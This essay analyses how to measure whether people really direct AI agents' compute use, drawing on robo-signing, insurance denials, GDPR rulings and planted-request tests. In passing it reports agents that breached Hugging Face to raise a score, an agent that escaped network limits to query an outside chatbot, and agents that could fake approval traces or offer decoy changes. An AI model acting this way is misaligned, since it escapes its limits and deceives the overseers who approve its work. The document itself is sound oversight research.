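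Hospitals have had some success ranking alerts by severity. Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals in 2009 and found that doctors accepted 29 per cent of moderately serious drug alerts where the software ranked them, and 10 per cent where it did not. Making an alert very hard to override has a stronger effect. In a randomised trial by Strom and colleagues (2010), clinicians responded as intended to 57 per cent of such alerts about a dangerous drug combination, compared with 14 per cent in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A company that blocked every large job until someone had studied it would also have to expect some harmful delays.

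Reviewers can also commit to their own answer before they see the machine's. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two other ways of slowing people down in a study of 199 participants. Together, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective ones least. A research director could write down which experiments should get the chips before opening the agent's proposal.

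Approval also depends on what the reviewer is asked to judge. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of single permission requests. Users may reject a plan just to adjust it, so the gap overstates the difference in care. But a plan describes something the user wants and can judge, and a single command often doesn't. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific workloads, applies a related idea. At its middle level of autonomy, an agent can freely read logs and edit files in the user's project, but a person must confirm every workflow it submits. At the highest level, called autopilot, the agent can submit workflows without confirmation.

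Replacing the human reviewer with an automated check has produced the largest measured gain. Anthropic's check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the tester experiment. Inside the company, it also stopped Claude from carrying out a mass shutdown that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The check makes agents safer, but its approvals come from a program, so they are not evidence that people direct the work.

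Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to important systems. Someone asked to approve two such changes a week may examine them better than someone asked to approve fifty an hour. But asking less often is unlikely to be enough, because the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

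## Which traces separate a real decision from a rubber stamp?

A careful approval and a rubber stamp can leave the same signature, so an investigator has to look at other traces, such as how long the approver took and what they turned down. Lawyers and journalists have done this in two American industries where companies needed more documents signed than the signers could read.

### Foreclosure affidavits and insurance denials

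In many US states a lender must go to court before taking a borrower's home, and it usually proves the debt with an affidavit, a written statement that somebody swears is true. At GMAC Mortgage, a large loan company, Jeffrey Stephan signed these affidavits and led a team of 14 who prepared them. Thomas Cox, the lawyer for a Maine homeowner named Nicole Bradbury, questioned Stephan under oath on 7 June 2010. According to the transcript, Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day.

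That allows 72 seconds per document in an eight-hour day. Stephan used the time to compare the main figures and the borrower's name with GMAC's computer system. He did not read the other paragraphs or inspect the exhibits, and he never appeared before the notary who certified his signature. He testified that all this followed company procedure and that his pay did not depend on how many documents he signed.

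Stephan kept no log, and each affidavit looked normal by itself. Lawyers exposed the practice, which became known as robo-signing, by asking signers what they did. A Chase employee questioned in Florida a month earlier claimed only "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to ProPublica.

ABA Journal's *Ally Employee's Admission Could Pave Way to Nationwide Foreclosure Challenges* reports that GMAC halted evictions in 23 states that September. In a statement reprinted in National Mortgage Professional's *GMAC Apologizes for Actions of Robo-Signer* (2010), the company said it began foreclosures only after months of missed payments, when other remedies had failed. That may have been true of most borrowers, but a judge could not have identified the exceptions from affidavits that nobody had properly checked. The Maine court found that the Bradbury affidavit was in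 bad faith and ordered Fannie Mae, which owned the mortgage, to pay Bradbury's legal costs. In 2012 GMAC's parent company and four large banks settled with the federal government and 49 states for about $25 billion.

The health insurer Cigna uses software that compares each medical procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flags mismatches, and a company doctor then signs the denials in batches. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work in total. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would have taken about 40 hours at the average speed. These counts came from a spreadsheet that Cigna sent its doctors every month to show how many cases each had cleared.

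Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine screenings. It denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. Alan Muney, the former executive who built the system, said no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and individual review would cost too much. In his view, the software only identified claims Cigna was entitled to refuse.

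A doctor's review matters because the software's rules can be wrong. Dopke denied a claim for a vitamin D test that had correctly diagnosed a deficiency, and an outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test. Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal, so a small number of reversals would have been poor evidence that the denials were sound.

Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. In California, two Cigna members sued the company in federal court, alleging that it had failed to review claims fairly, according to The Hospitalist. In March 2025 the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed.

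Volume alone was stronger evidence against Cigna than against GMAC, because nobody can open and read a medical file in 1.2 seconds. Stephan's 72 seconds were enough for the checks he described, so his testimony was needed to establish that he did nothing more.

### What European law asks of a human reviewer

European regulators and courts have had to define a real human decision because of Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). With some exceptions, it prohibits decisions that significantly affect individuals and rest solely on automated processing. Companies can be tempted to get around the rule by adding a person who signs whatever the software recommends. Article 22 would not apply to the approval of a training job, but the tests for detecting this kind of rubber stamp are useful there too.

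Guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities require human involvement to be more than "a token gesture". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises them as requiring that the reviewer have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, turned this into practical questions in its consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), and published final guidance that July. The consultation document asks how many cases a reviewer handles each day, whether the reviewer can get information that the algorithm lacks, and what happens to reviewers who disagree with the algorithm. In one of its examples, Polish employment offices told staff that the system recorded every change they made. Staff had the formal right to overrule the algorithm but rarely did, because they feared punishment for mistakes.

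The Dutch courts had to decide how much proof a company must give that humans were involved in its decisions. Drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud demanded an explanation, which they were entitled to if the decisions were fully automated. Uber replied that specialists investigated each fraud signal and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account. The court of first instance accepted this description as showing meaningful human intervention, according to the law firm De Clercq.

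On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", as the barristers' chambers Fountain Court reports. According to TaxiPoint, Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear, and the drivers had no chance to be heard. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver before a final decision. The appeal court wanted evidence that the procedure worked in practice as it was supposed to, while the lower court had accepted a description of it.

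In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the appeal court applied Article 22 to automated fraud scores and ride allocation as well as to dismissals. The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and the bank decided on the loan. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, if an AI agent ranks proposed experiments and a manager nearly always funds the top five, the ranking largely determines how the company uses its compute.

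Regulators can fine companies heavily for having no human review. In 2026 the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 over automatic deactivations between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. In *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator CNIL describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed. It says it never automated permanent deactivations, according to a Reuters report excerpted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

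The table applies these legal tests to compute.

| Requirement | Legal source | Possible evidence for a compute approval |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to refuse | EU guidelines, Dutch guidance | Refused jobs that stayed refused |
| Competence | EU guidelines, Uber ruling | The approver's training and results on test requests |
| Information | EU guidelines, Dutch guidance | Files and earlier results that the approver opened |
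| Time | Dutch guidance | Requests per approver per day |
| Influence on the result | Dutch guidance, SCHUFA ruling | How often the outcome differs from the agent's proposal |

### What each trace can establish

The number of requests per approver is the easiest of these traces to collect. It limits how long the approver could have spent reading each request. Someone who approves 150 jobs in an eight-hour day can spend an average of at most 3.2 minutes on each. A high number is much stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than a low number is of real review, because an approver with two requests a week can still approve both without reading them.

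Review time can be measured for each request, but it may overstate actual review because a page can stay open while the reviewer is away. How review time varies across requests is more informative than the average. A careful reviewer should need longer for a new 2,000-line training script than for a repeat of last week's job with one setting changed. If both take about eight seconds, the reviewer probably isn't reading the script.

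A record of the files an approver opened can similarly rule out a careful review. If the approver never opened the training plan, and nobody presented it at a meeting, the approver can't have studied it before approving it. Opening the plan is much weaker evidence that they did. The record also needs to identify which version they opened, since an agent might revise the plan after the approver reads it.

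A manager's questions are better evidence of a real decision when they are specific to the request. "Have we considered the risks?" could be asked about any job, while "Why does this need 64 GPUs when the last one ran on 16?" suggests that the manager compared the two. Even a specific question is little evidence if the manager approves the job before anyone answers it.

Changes to the plan show human influence more directly, because an investigator can compare the version the agent submitted with the one that ran. The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Reducing a budget from 64 GPUs to 60 may not affect the experiment's design, but replacing one test dataset can change what the company learns.

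The order of events can settle some cases. If a job began at 2 a.m. and the manager approved it at 9:10 that morning, the approval can't have caused the launch, although the manager could still have stopped the run. Investigators should compare the approval time with the job's first start, not a restart, and check for commitments made before the approval. A manager may sign a week before launch, but if the company has already reserved the chips and promised the model to a customer, the manager may no longer have a realistic option to refuse.

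What happens after a refusal also helps show whether the manager had real authority. If a rejected job reappears the next day under another approver, or as ten smaller jobs that need no approval, the manager who refused it had little. An investigator can find such cases by comparing the code and data of rejected jobs with those of jobs that ran in the following weeks.

### How many approvals in a row are suspicious?

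An approver who never refuses a request may be receiving only good ones. Suppose 2 per cent of requests are bad, and a careful approver catches 90 per cent of them and approves everything else. The approver then refuses 1.8 per cent of all requests, and the probability of n approvals in a row is 0.982^n. The table gives this probability for different shares of bad requests.

| Share of requests that are bad | 50 approvals in a row | 200 in a row | 1,000 in a row |
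|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cent | 80 per cent | 41 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 40 per cent | 2.6 per cent | Almost zero |
| 10 per cent | 0.9 per cent | Almost zero | Almost zero |

If 2 per cent of requests are bad, a careful reviewer could easily approve 50 in a row, but 200 in a row would be surprising. What an investigator should conclude from such a streak also depends on what they already believed. Suppose they believed that one approver in ten is a rubber stamp who never refuses and that the rest are careful. The probability that a particular approver is a rubber stamp then rises from 10 per cent to 22 per cent after 50 straight approvals, and to 81 per cent after 200.

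In a company with 40 careful approvers who each handle 200 requests, about one will approve all 200 by chance. An investigator who searches the whole company for the longest run of approvals and accuses that person of rubber-stamping may well be wrong.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the true share of bad requests. If automated checks remove most of the bad ones first, the share might be 0.5 per cent, and 200 straight approvals would be quite normal. The company can estimate the share by having independent experts re-examine a random sample of approved requests. If 2 per cent of the original requests were bad, 300 approved by someone who rubber-stamps everything would contain about six bad ones, while 300 approved by a careful reviewer would contain fewer than one on average.

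This second reading also exposes an approver who refuses 2 per cent of requests at random to look diligent. That rate is close to a careful reviewer's 1.8 per cent, but nearly all the refused requests would be sound.

### Planting bad requests

A company can plant bad requests itself instead of estimating what share of requests are bad. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens recommends recurring "mystery-shopping" exercises, in which an organisation introduces misleading data or outputs and checks whether the reviewer catches them. For compute, a test team might submit a job that uses a forbidden dataset, asks for ten times the chips it needs or has nothing to do with the project paying for it. The cluster's software would have to recognise the planted job and block it even if someone approved it.

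A careful reviewer who catches 90 per cent of bad requests would miss two planted ones in a row only 1 per cent of the time, so two misses are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the 200 ordinary approvals in the earlier example. Ten planted requests are enough to distinguish this reviewer from one who catches 10 per cent, because the careful reviewer will almost always catch at least six and the other almost never will.

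Estimating a very low detection rate requires more tests. If an approver refuses none of 60 planted requests, the rate is probably below 5 per cent, because someone who caught 5 per cent would miss all 60 only 4.6 per cent of the time. For a manager who approves two large jobs a week, 60 tests would equal more than half a year of normal approvals. A company could instead give each of several hundred approvers one test and measure the group, as Anthropic did with the testers who approved dangerous commands. A group as large as Anthropic's gives a margin of error of about two percentage points, although one test gives little information about any one person.

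Airports routinely test their screeners with planted threats. Threat image projection software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. When screeners see a threat, they press a button, and the software reveals that the picture was false and records the result. Screeners get practice with objects they almost never see in real bags, and supervisors get a detection rate for each person. Undercover inspectors test the rest of the checkpoint. In 2015 ABC News reported that American investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past screeners in 67 of 70 tests, a detection rate of about 4 per cent, with a plausible range of 1 to 12 per cent.

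Planted tests can overstate how well reviewers perform the rest of the time. They will concentrate if they learn that a test is under way, and frequent tests make bad requests less rare and so easier to notice. A company that designs its own tests could also raise its scores by planting only obvious problems, such as a forbidden dataset in the first line of a request, and no subtle errors in the code.

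A reviewer can catch every bad request and still leave the agent to choose among the good ones. To measure the agent's influence on those choices, a company could adapt another of the Dutch regulator's suggestions, which is to give reviewers some cases without the algorithm's output. Suppose managers choose between pairs of sound experiments, and half the time they see which one the agent recommends. If they pick the recommended experiment 55 per cent of the time when the recommendation is hidden and 90 per cent when they see it, the recommendation is deciding many of the close cases.

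### Producing the traces without the judgement

Once a company rewards approvers for good traces, the approvers have a reason to produce them whether or not they think about the request. A manager can open every file, wait four minutes and ask one question per job. An AI agent with access to the manager's computer could do the same faster, vary the waiting times to look natural, and write the justification. A well-argued reason for approval used to be some evidence of thought because it took effort to write, but a model can now produce one for each of 300 projects in minutes.

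Agents could also learn to give reviewers something harmless to change. Programmers tell a story about an artist on the 1988 computer game *Battle Chess* who expected the producer to demand a change to everything, and so gave the queen a pet duck. The producer approved the animation and asked only for the duck to be removed. An agent that learned from past approvals might request 80 GPUs when it needed 64, and let the manager cut the number. The log would show a reviewer who regularly made changes, even though the agent's experiments ran as planned.

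Some traces are harder to fake because no single person or program controls them. To falsify the order of approval and launch, someone would need to alter records in both the approval system and the scheduler, and perhaps the power records too. A refusal is also persuasive if the approver stood by it despite a delayed product and an angry director. A note showing that a manager chose the experiments before seeing the agent's proposal is evidence of an independent view, provided that another system recorded when the note was written and the manager didn't get the choice from a different model.

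A good score on planted requests is hard to fake as long as the test team keeps them secret, but an approver can earn one without personally judging anything. Suppose Ines's manager sends every request to a second AI model and refuses whatever it flags. If the model catches 95 per cent of bad requests, the manager will score better than most careful people. The company may be safer, but the test has measured the model's judgment rather than the manager's. Testing the manager without AI tools would show how well they can judge requests alone, but not whether they do so on an ordinary working day.

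Direct questions are still useful. Every quarter, an investigator could pick a few of the largest jobs and ask the approvers, without warning or notes, what each job was for, which alternative they had rejected and what result would have made them stop it. Forgetting one job proves little. Stephan did not remember signing the Bradbury affidavit, but even a careful person who signed thousands of documents a month would probably have forgotten it. He did remember his routine, and Cox showed how little it involved by asking whether he read every paragraph.

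## How should work that people authorised only in general terms be counted?

Nobody approves most jobs individually, so an investigator has no approver to question about them. They run under a project budget, a company policy or a timetable that somebody set up months earlier. Anyone measuring how much of a company's compute people direct has to choose how to count these jobs, and that choice can change the total far more than errors in the logs can.

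### Approving, delegating and being able to stop

The strictest answer is the approval view, which holds that every large job needs its own human decision because someone who gives general permission can't know what others will do with it. British officials in the eighteenth century used general warrants to search whatever houses they liked, and the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution requires a warrant to describe the particular place to be searched and the things to be seized. A research budget is similarly open-ended if an agent spends it in June on a method nobody had heard of when a manager signed it in January.

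This argument is most persuasive for the biggest training runs, which are few, can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and may produce a model with unfamiliar abilities. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This documentation would give a decision-maker something specific to accept or reject. The requirement would be self-defeating for ordinary jobs, because reviewers who face thousands of requests a day soon stop reading them.

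On the delegation view, people direct compute by setting goals and limits, just as they direct a firm. The owner of a restaurant chain doesn't approve each meal, and the business would run worse if they tried. If work counted as human-directed only when someone in charge approved it individually, no large organisation would ever have been under human direction, even when all its workers were human.

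Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a project from April 2026 that fits this view well. Agents based on Claude studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. Nobody approved the individual experiments, but all the spending went towards the problem people had chosen.

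The comparison with a firm is weaker where agents differ from employees. An employee usually knows much of what the boss would object to, and can be fired or sued for ignoring it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a goal and a limit, and they went outside the limit to get a better score. The wording of the goal also matters, because "improve the coding model" permits almost anything.

On the stopping view, people direct a workload if they can notice what it is doing and end it. An airline captain may not touch the controls for hours but is still in command, because they are watching and can disconnect the autopilot. One team with good monitoring can cover thousands of jobs, including ones that turn out in ways no approver could have foreseen. But stopping a job doesn't undo what it has already done. A person who can only stop jobs also has little say in which ones start, and may end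 up choosing among projects that agents invented.

### Reasons and responsibility

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a test that doesn't depend on when somebody gave permission. They were writing mainly about autonomous weapons, which campaigners and diplomats wanted to keep under "meaningful human control" but had not agreed on what the phrase meant. They argue that a person in the loop is not enough, since that person may lack the information or the ability to influence the outcome. Their test has two conditions, which draw on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility.

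The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts of its situation, so its behaviour should change if those reasons change. The tracing condition requires the outcome to be traceable to at least one person who designed or operates the system, understands what it can do, and recognises that others may justifiably hold them responsible for its effects.

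Suppose an engineer scheduled a nightly test of a product in 2024, the company dropped the product in 2025, and the test still runs. A person set it up, but nobody has a reason to run it any more, so it fails the tracking condition. An agent that ends its experiments on the same product once it learns of the cancellation meets the condition, even if nobody approved those experiments individually.

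Naming a budget holder satisfies the tracing condition only if that person understands what the agents can do with the budget. Understanding this is harder when the agents do most of the work. *When AI builds itself* quotes an Anthropic employee describing days when everything breaks for no apparent reason and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Job records show only what happened, but tracking depends on what would have happened if people had wanted something else. An investigator can partly test this when plans change. If managers cancel a project, the investigator can measure how long its jobs continue and check whether agents restart similar work under another budget. The investigator also has to decide whose reasons matter, because a workload might respond perfectly to a research director who wants a stronger model by spring and not at all to a board that wants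 a slower schedule.

### Reviews, pauses and halts at OpenAI

OpenAI's safety measures show how people can exercise authority at several levels above the single job. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Staff must review the safety of both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document. The move to internal deployment is a large one because it gives the model access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure.

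Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which the company has been rewriting since August, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards, the company's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the process. Identifiable people make each of these decisions, but the decisions are about a model. Once staff can use the model, it may run thousands of jobs that no reviewer considered.

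Pauses affect whole classes of work. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that staff reviewed workloads one by one before resuming them. For a short time, each job that had been running under a general permission needed its own decision. The pause is good evidence of real authority, because a company that had to keep training would not have stopped.

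A second pause followed a smaller incident. On 20 September, an agent doing a training task with a search tool found a gap in the network settings and sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, a monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking it three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

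OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system the company built to halt individual jobs. The system connects every research workload that runs inference, including the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, and stops the model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt happens in the shared software that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written a stop function. The models' output also stops if Control Room itself fails.

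The 35 seconds begin when somebody decides to halt the job, so they don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and agree on what to do. That can take much longer, as it did in September. In July, agents left each other messages for weeks before anyone understood what they were doing, and a fast halt would not have helped until then.

| Level | What people decide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
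| Stage review | Whether a model may have wider access and more users | Which jobs it then runs |
| Pause | Whether a class of training continues | Which experiments to resume, unless staff review each one |
| Halt | Whether a particular job continues | Whether it should have started |

Some halts are automatic. Under a rule that people wrote, the system stops a training job and calls the security staff if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. An analyst measuring how often staff intervene would have to separate these halts from the ones a person ordered.

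### What does Anthropic's 26 per cent measure?

Anthropic has tried to measure direction by looking at the work itself. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research and development is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how developers allocate compute. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

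Claude can "lead" work in this sense while people supervise it. The 26 per cent is therefore not work that escaped human direction, and someone who holds the delegation view could count all of it as human-directed. *When AI builds itself* sketches the usual division of labour at the company, in which people supply the goal and Claude can work out the method. When that essay was written, Claude was still much worse than people at choosing which goals to pursue.

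Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and they may share blind spots with the system they rated. A rater that works from written records would also miss a conversation at a whiteboard, and so credit Claude with an idea that a researcher had already explained to a colleague. It could make the opposite mistake if the researcher got the idea from Claude and typed it up without saying so. These errors could shift the figure by several points in either direction, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from under 1 to 26 per cent, provided the raters and their instructions stayed the same. Having people rate a random sample of the work without seeing the models' ratings would help estimate the error.

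Launch records can't supply this estimate, because the person or program that starts a job may not be the one leading the work. A researcher might design a study in detail and have an agent submit its 300 jobs. The records would show that the agent started them all, although the researcher led the work. Or Claude might choose the question and write the code, while a researcher types the command that starts the run. Research also includes reading, planning and interpreting results, much of which never appears as a separate job.

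The two kinds of measure also use different units. Work that takes a researcher a month may need a single chip, while a one-line decision may commit 10,000 chips. So Claude could lead 26 per cent of the work and account for 5 per cent or 60 per cent of the research compute.

### The same hundred units, counted four ways

Suppose a developer used 100 units of research compute last month. People approved each of the jobs that used 40 of those units. Agents started jobs that used another 35, within budgets that people had set for stated projects. Jobs on standing schedules, such as nightly tests with no current budget or end date, used 20. The remaining 5 are untraceable because the records don't connect them to any person, project or schedule. The developer monitors all the traceable jobs and can halt them.

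| How the work started | Units used | Approval view | Delegation view | Stopping view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual approval | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Agents within a human budget | 35 | 0 | 35 | 35 |
| Standing schedules | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Untraceable | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human direction | 100 | 40 | 75 | 95 |

Human direction is 40, 75 or 95 per cent depending on which view is used, even though the facts are agreed. The totals rise from left to right only because of how the example is set up. If 10 of the 40 approved units had run on machines outside the halt system, the stopping view would give 85 per cent. If a manager had renewed the nightly tests last week with a purpose and a spending limit, the delegation view would give 95 per cent.

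The figure of 40 approved units may be too high, because reviewers may have approved some requests without properly checking them. Suppose the company planted bad requests among the real ones and reviewers caught 60 per cent of the planted requests. Multiplying 40 by 0.6 gives an adjusted figure of 24.

#### Is the discount fair?

The multiplication treats the share of bad requests that reviewers catch as the share of approvals that involved a real decision. The two shares can be very different. If reviewers study 60 per cent of requests, approve the rest without studying them, and catch every bad request they study, 24 units is about right. But if they study every request and miss subtle problems in 40 per cent of the bad ones, all 40 units had a considered decision behind them, even though some of those decisions were wrong.

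The true figure could also be below 24, because reviewers who catch bad requests may still let the agent choose among the good ones.

Discounting only the individual approvals is unfair to the approval view. People who set budgets can also be careless, and a halt system is of little use if staff miss most of the jobs they should halt. If planted tests found that budget holders noticed only 40 per cent of improper uses of their budgets, the delegation view would give 24 plus 14, or 38. If staff noticed and stopped half of the planted harmful jobs, the stopping view would give 47.5. If a company compared a discounted 24 with an undiscounted 95, most of the difference would arise because it had tested one control and not the other.

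A single catch rate can also hide a difference between large and small jobs. Suppose 30 of the 40 units went to a few large jobs, where reviewers catch 80 per cent of bad requests, and 10 went to many small ones, where they catch 20 per cent. Weighting the catch rates by compute gives a discounted figure of 26 units. A random sample of requests would consist mostly of small jobs, so using its catch rate could give a figure close to 8.

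### Would such a number be valid?

A measure is valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. One test is whether it would change when human direction did. If a company quietly told its managers they could no longer refuse a job, the undiscounted approval figure would stay at 40, so it can't be a good measure of real authority by itself. The discounted figure should fall once the managers stop objecting to planted requests.

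The individually approved share can also fall when control improves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its compute use. If the developer in the example added 20 units of automatic monitoring, the total would rise to 120 and the individually approved share would drop from 40 to 33 per cent. It would make more sense to report the monitoring on a separate line.

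#### When the measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people use it as a target. Suppose a regulator wants people to approve at least 70 per cent of research compute individually. The developer could add an "approve" button to the jobs that agents start and report 75 per cent the following week. Its reviewers would then face many more requests. If this halved their catch rate to 30 per cent, the discounted figure would fall from 24 to 22.5, and the developer would have less real review than before.

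Under the delegation view, writing broader budgets is an even easier way to improve the score. A single budget for "research" would cover everything the agents start, as well as the nightly tests. An auditor could limit this by accepting only budgets that name a purpose, a maximum size and an end date, but somebody would still have to judge whether the purpose was specific enough.

#### Comparing companies

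Two companies can do identical research and report very different shares of their compute as approved by a person. Suppose both run 500 experiments of 2,000 chip-hours each. One submits them separately under a project budget and reports no individual approvals. The other bundles them into a single job of a million chip-hours, has a director sign it, and reports that a person approved all of the compute. The directors of both companies may know equally little about the experiments.

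Common definitions would make companies easier to compare, and the monthly reports proposed in California's SB 27 could supply a common total. Until companies use the same definitions, changes within one company are more informative than a ranking of several.

Outside checks also have limits. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several independent organisations monitor these measures from inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example of what such evaluators can publish. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence was also open to several interpretations. Readers can learn what a trusted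 evaluator concluded about one company, but they can't easily compare its reasoning with another evaluator's findings elsewhere.

#### Watching the people who approve

Calculating the discount means testing employees and recording what they read, how long they took and what they refused. Staff who expect their managers to see individual scores may refuse sound jobs to look careful, and may avoid approving anything unusual. The records also create a security risk, because a list of the people who can authorise the largest training runs would be useful to a spy or a thief.

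The company can calculate a company-wide figure without naming approvers by pooling the results of one planted request per approver. Publishing rates by team is more likely to identify individuals, since a team may have only two approvers. Investigating a particular run does require names, so the company could replace them with codes in its records and let evaluators see the key when they have a specific reason.

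#### Is good delegation a loss of control?

Advocates of delegation object more fundamentally that the approval view would penalise a company for managing well. An experienced research director picks good people, gives them clear goals and doesn't interfere. If agents come to deserve the same trust and the director manages them the same way, the director's score falls even though the research improves.

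Some evidence suggests that agents' choices can be better than people's. Anthropic examined 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, and had various Claude models propose the next step. Another Claude model, given the session's outcome, rated the suggestion of the best model from November 2025 above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time. For Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent. Anthropic selected moments when the human choice had room for improvement, so the models would probably do less well against researchers' ordinary decisions. But at moments like these, a company that insisted on the human choice would have wasted some of its compute.

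The complaint is a good reason not to treat a high score as an achievement. A chess player who copies every move from a computer will win more games and make fewer decisions, and both facts are useful to know. A measure of human direction does not measure the quality of the research, so a company should report that separately.

How worrying a low score is depends partly on whether people could still make the decisions themselves. A developer could test this by choosing a few projects at random each year and having researchers plan the next month's experiments without help from agents. If the work only slowed down, the developer could still do what it had delegated. If nobody on the team could say what to try next, the developer could still stop the research by cancelling the agents' jobs, but it could not continue the research without them.
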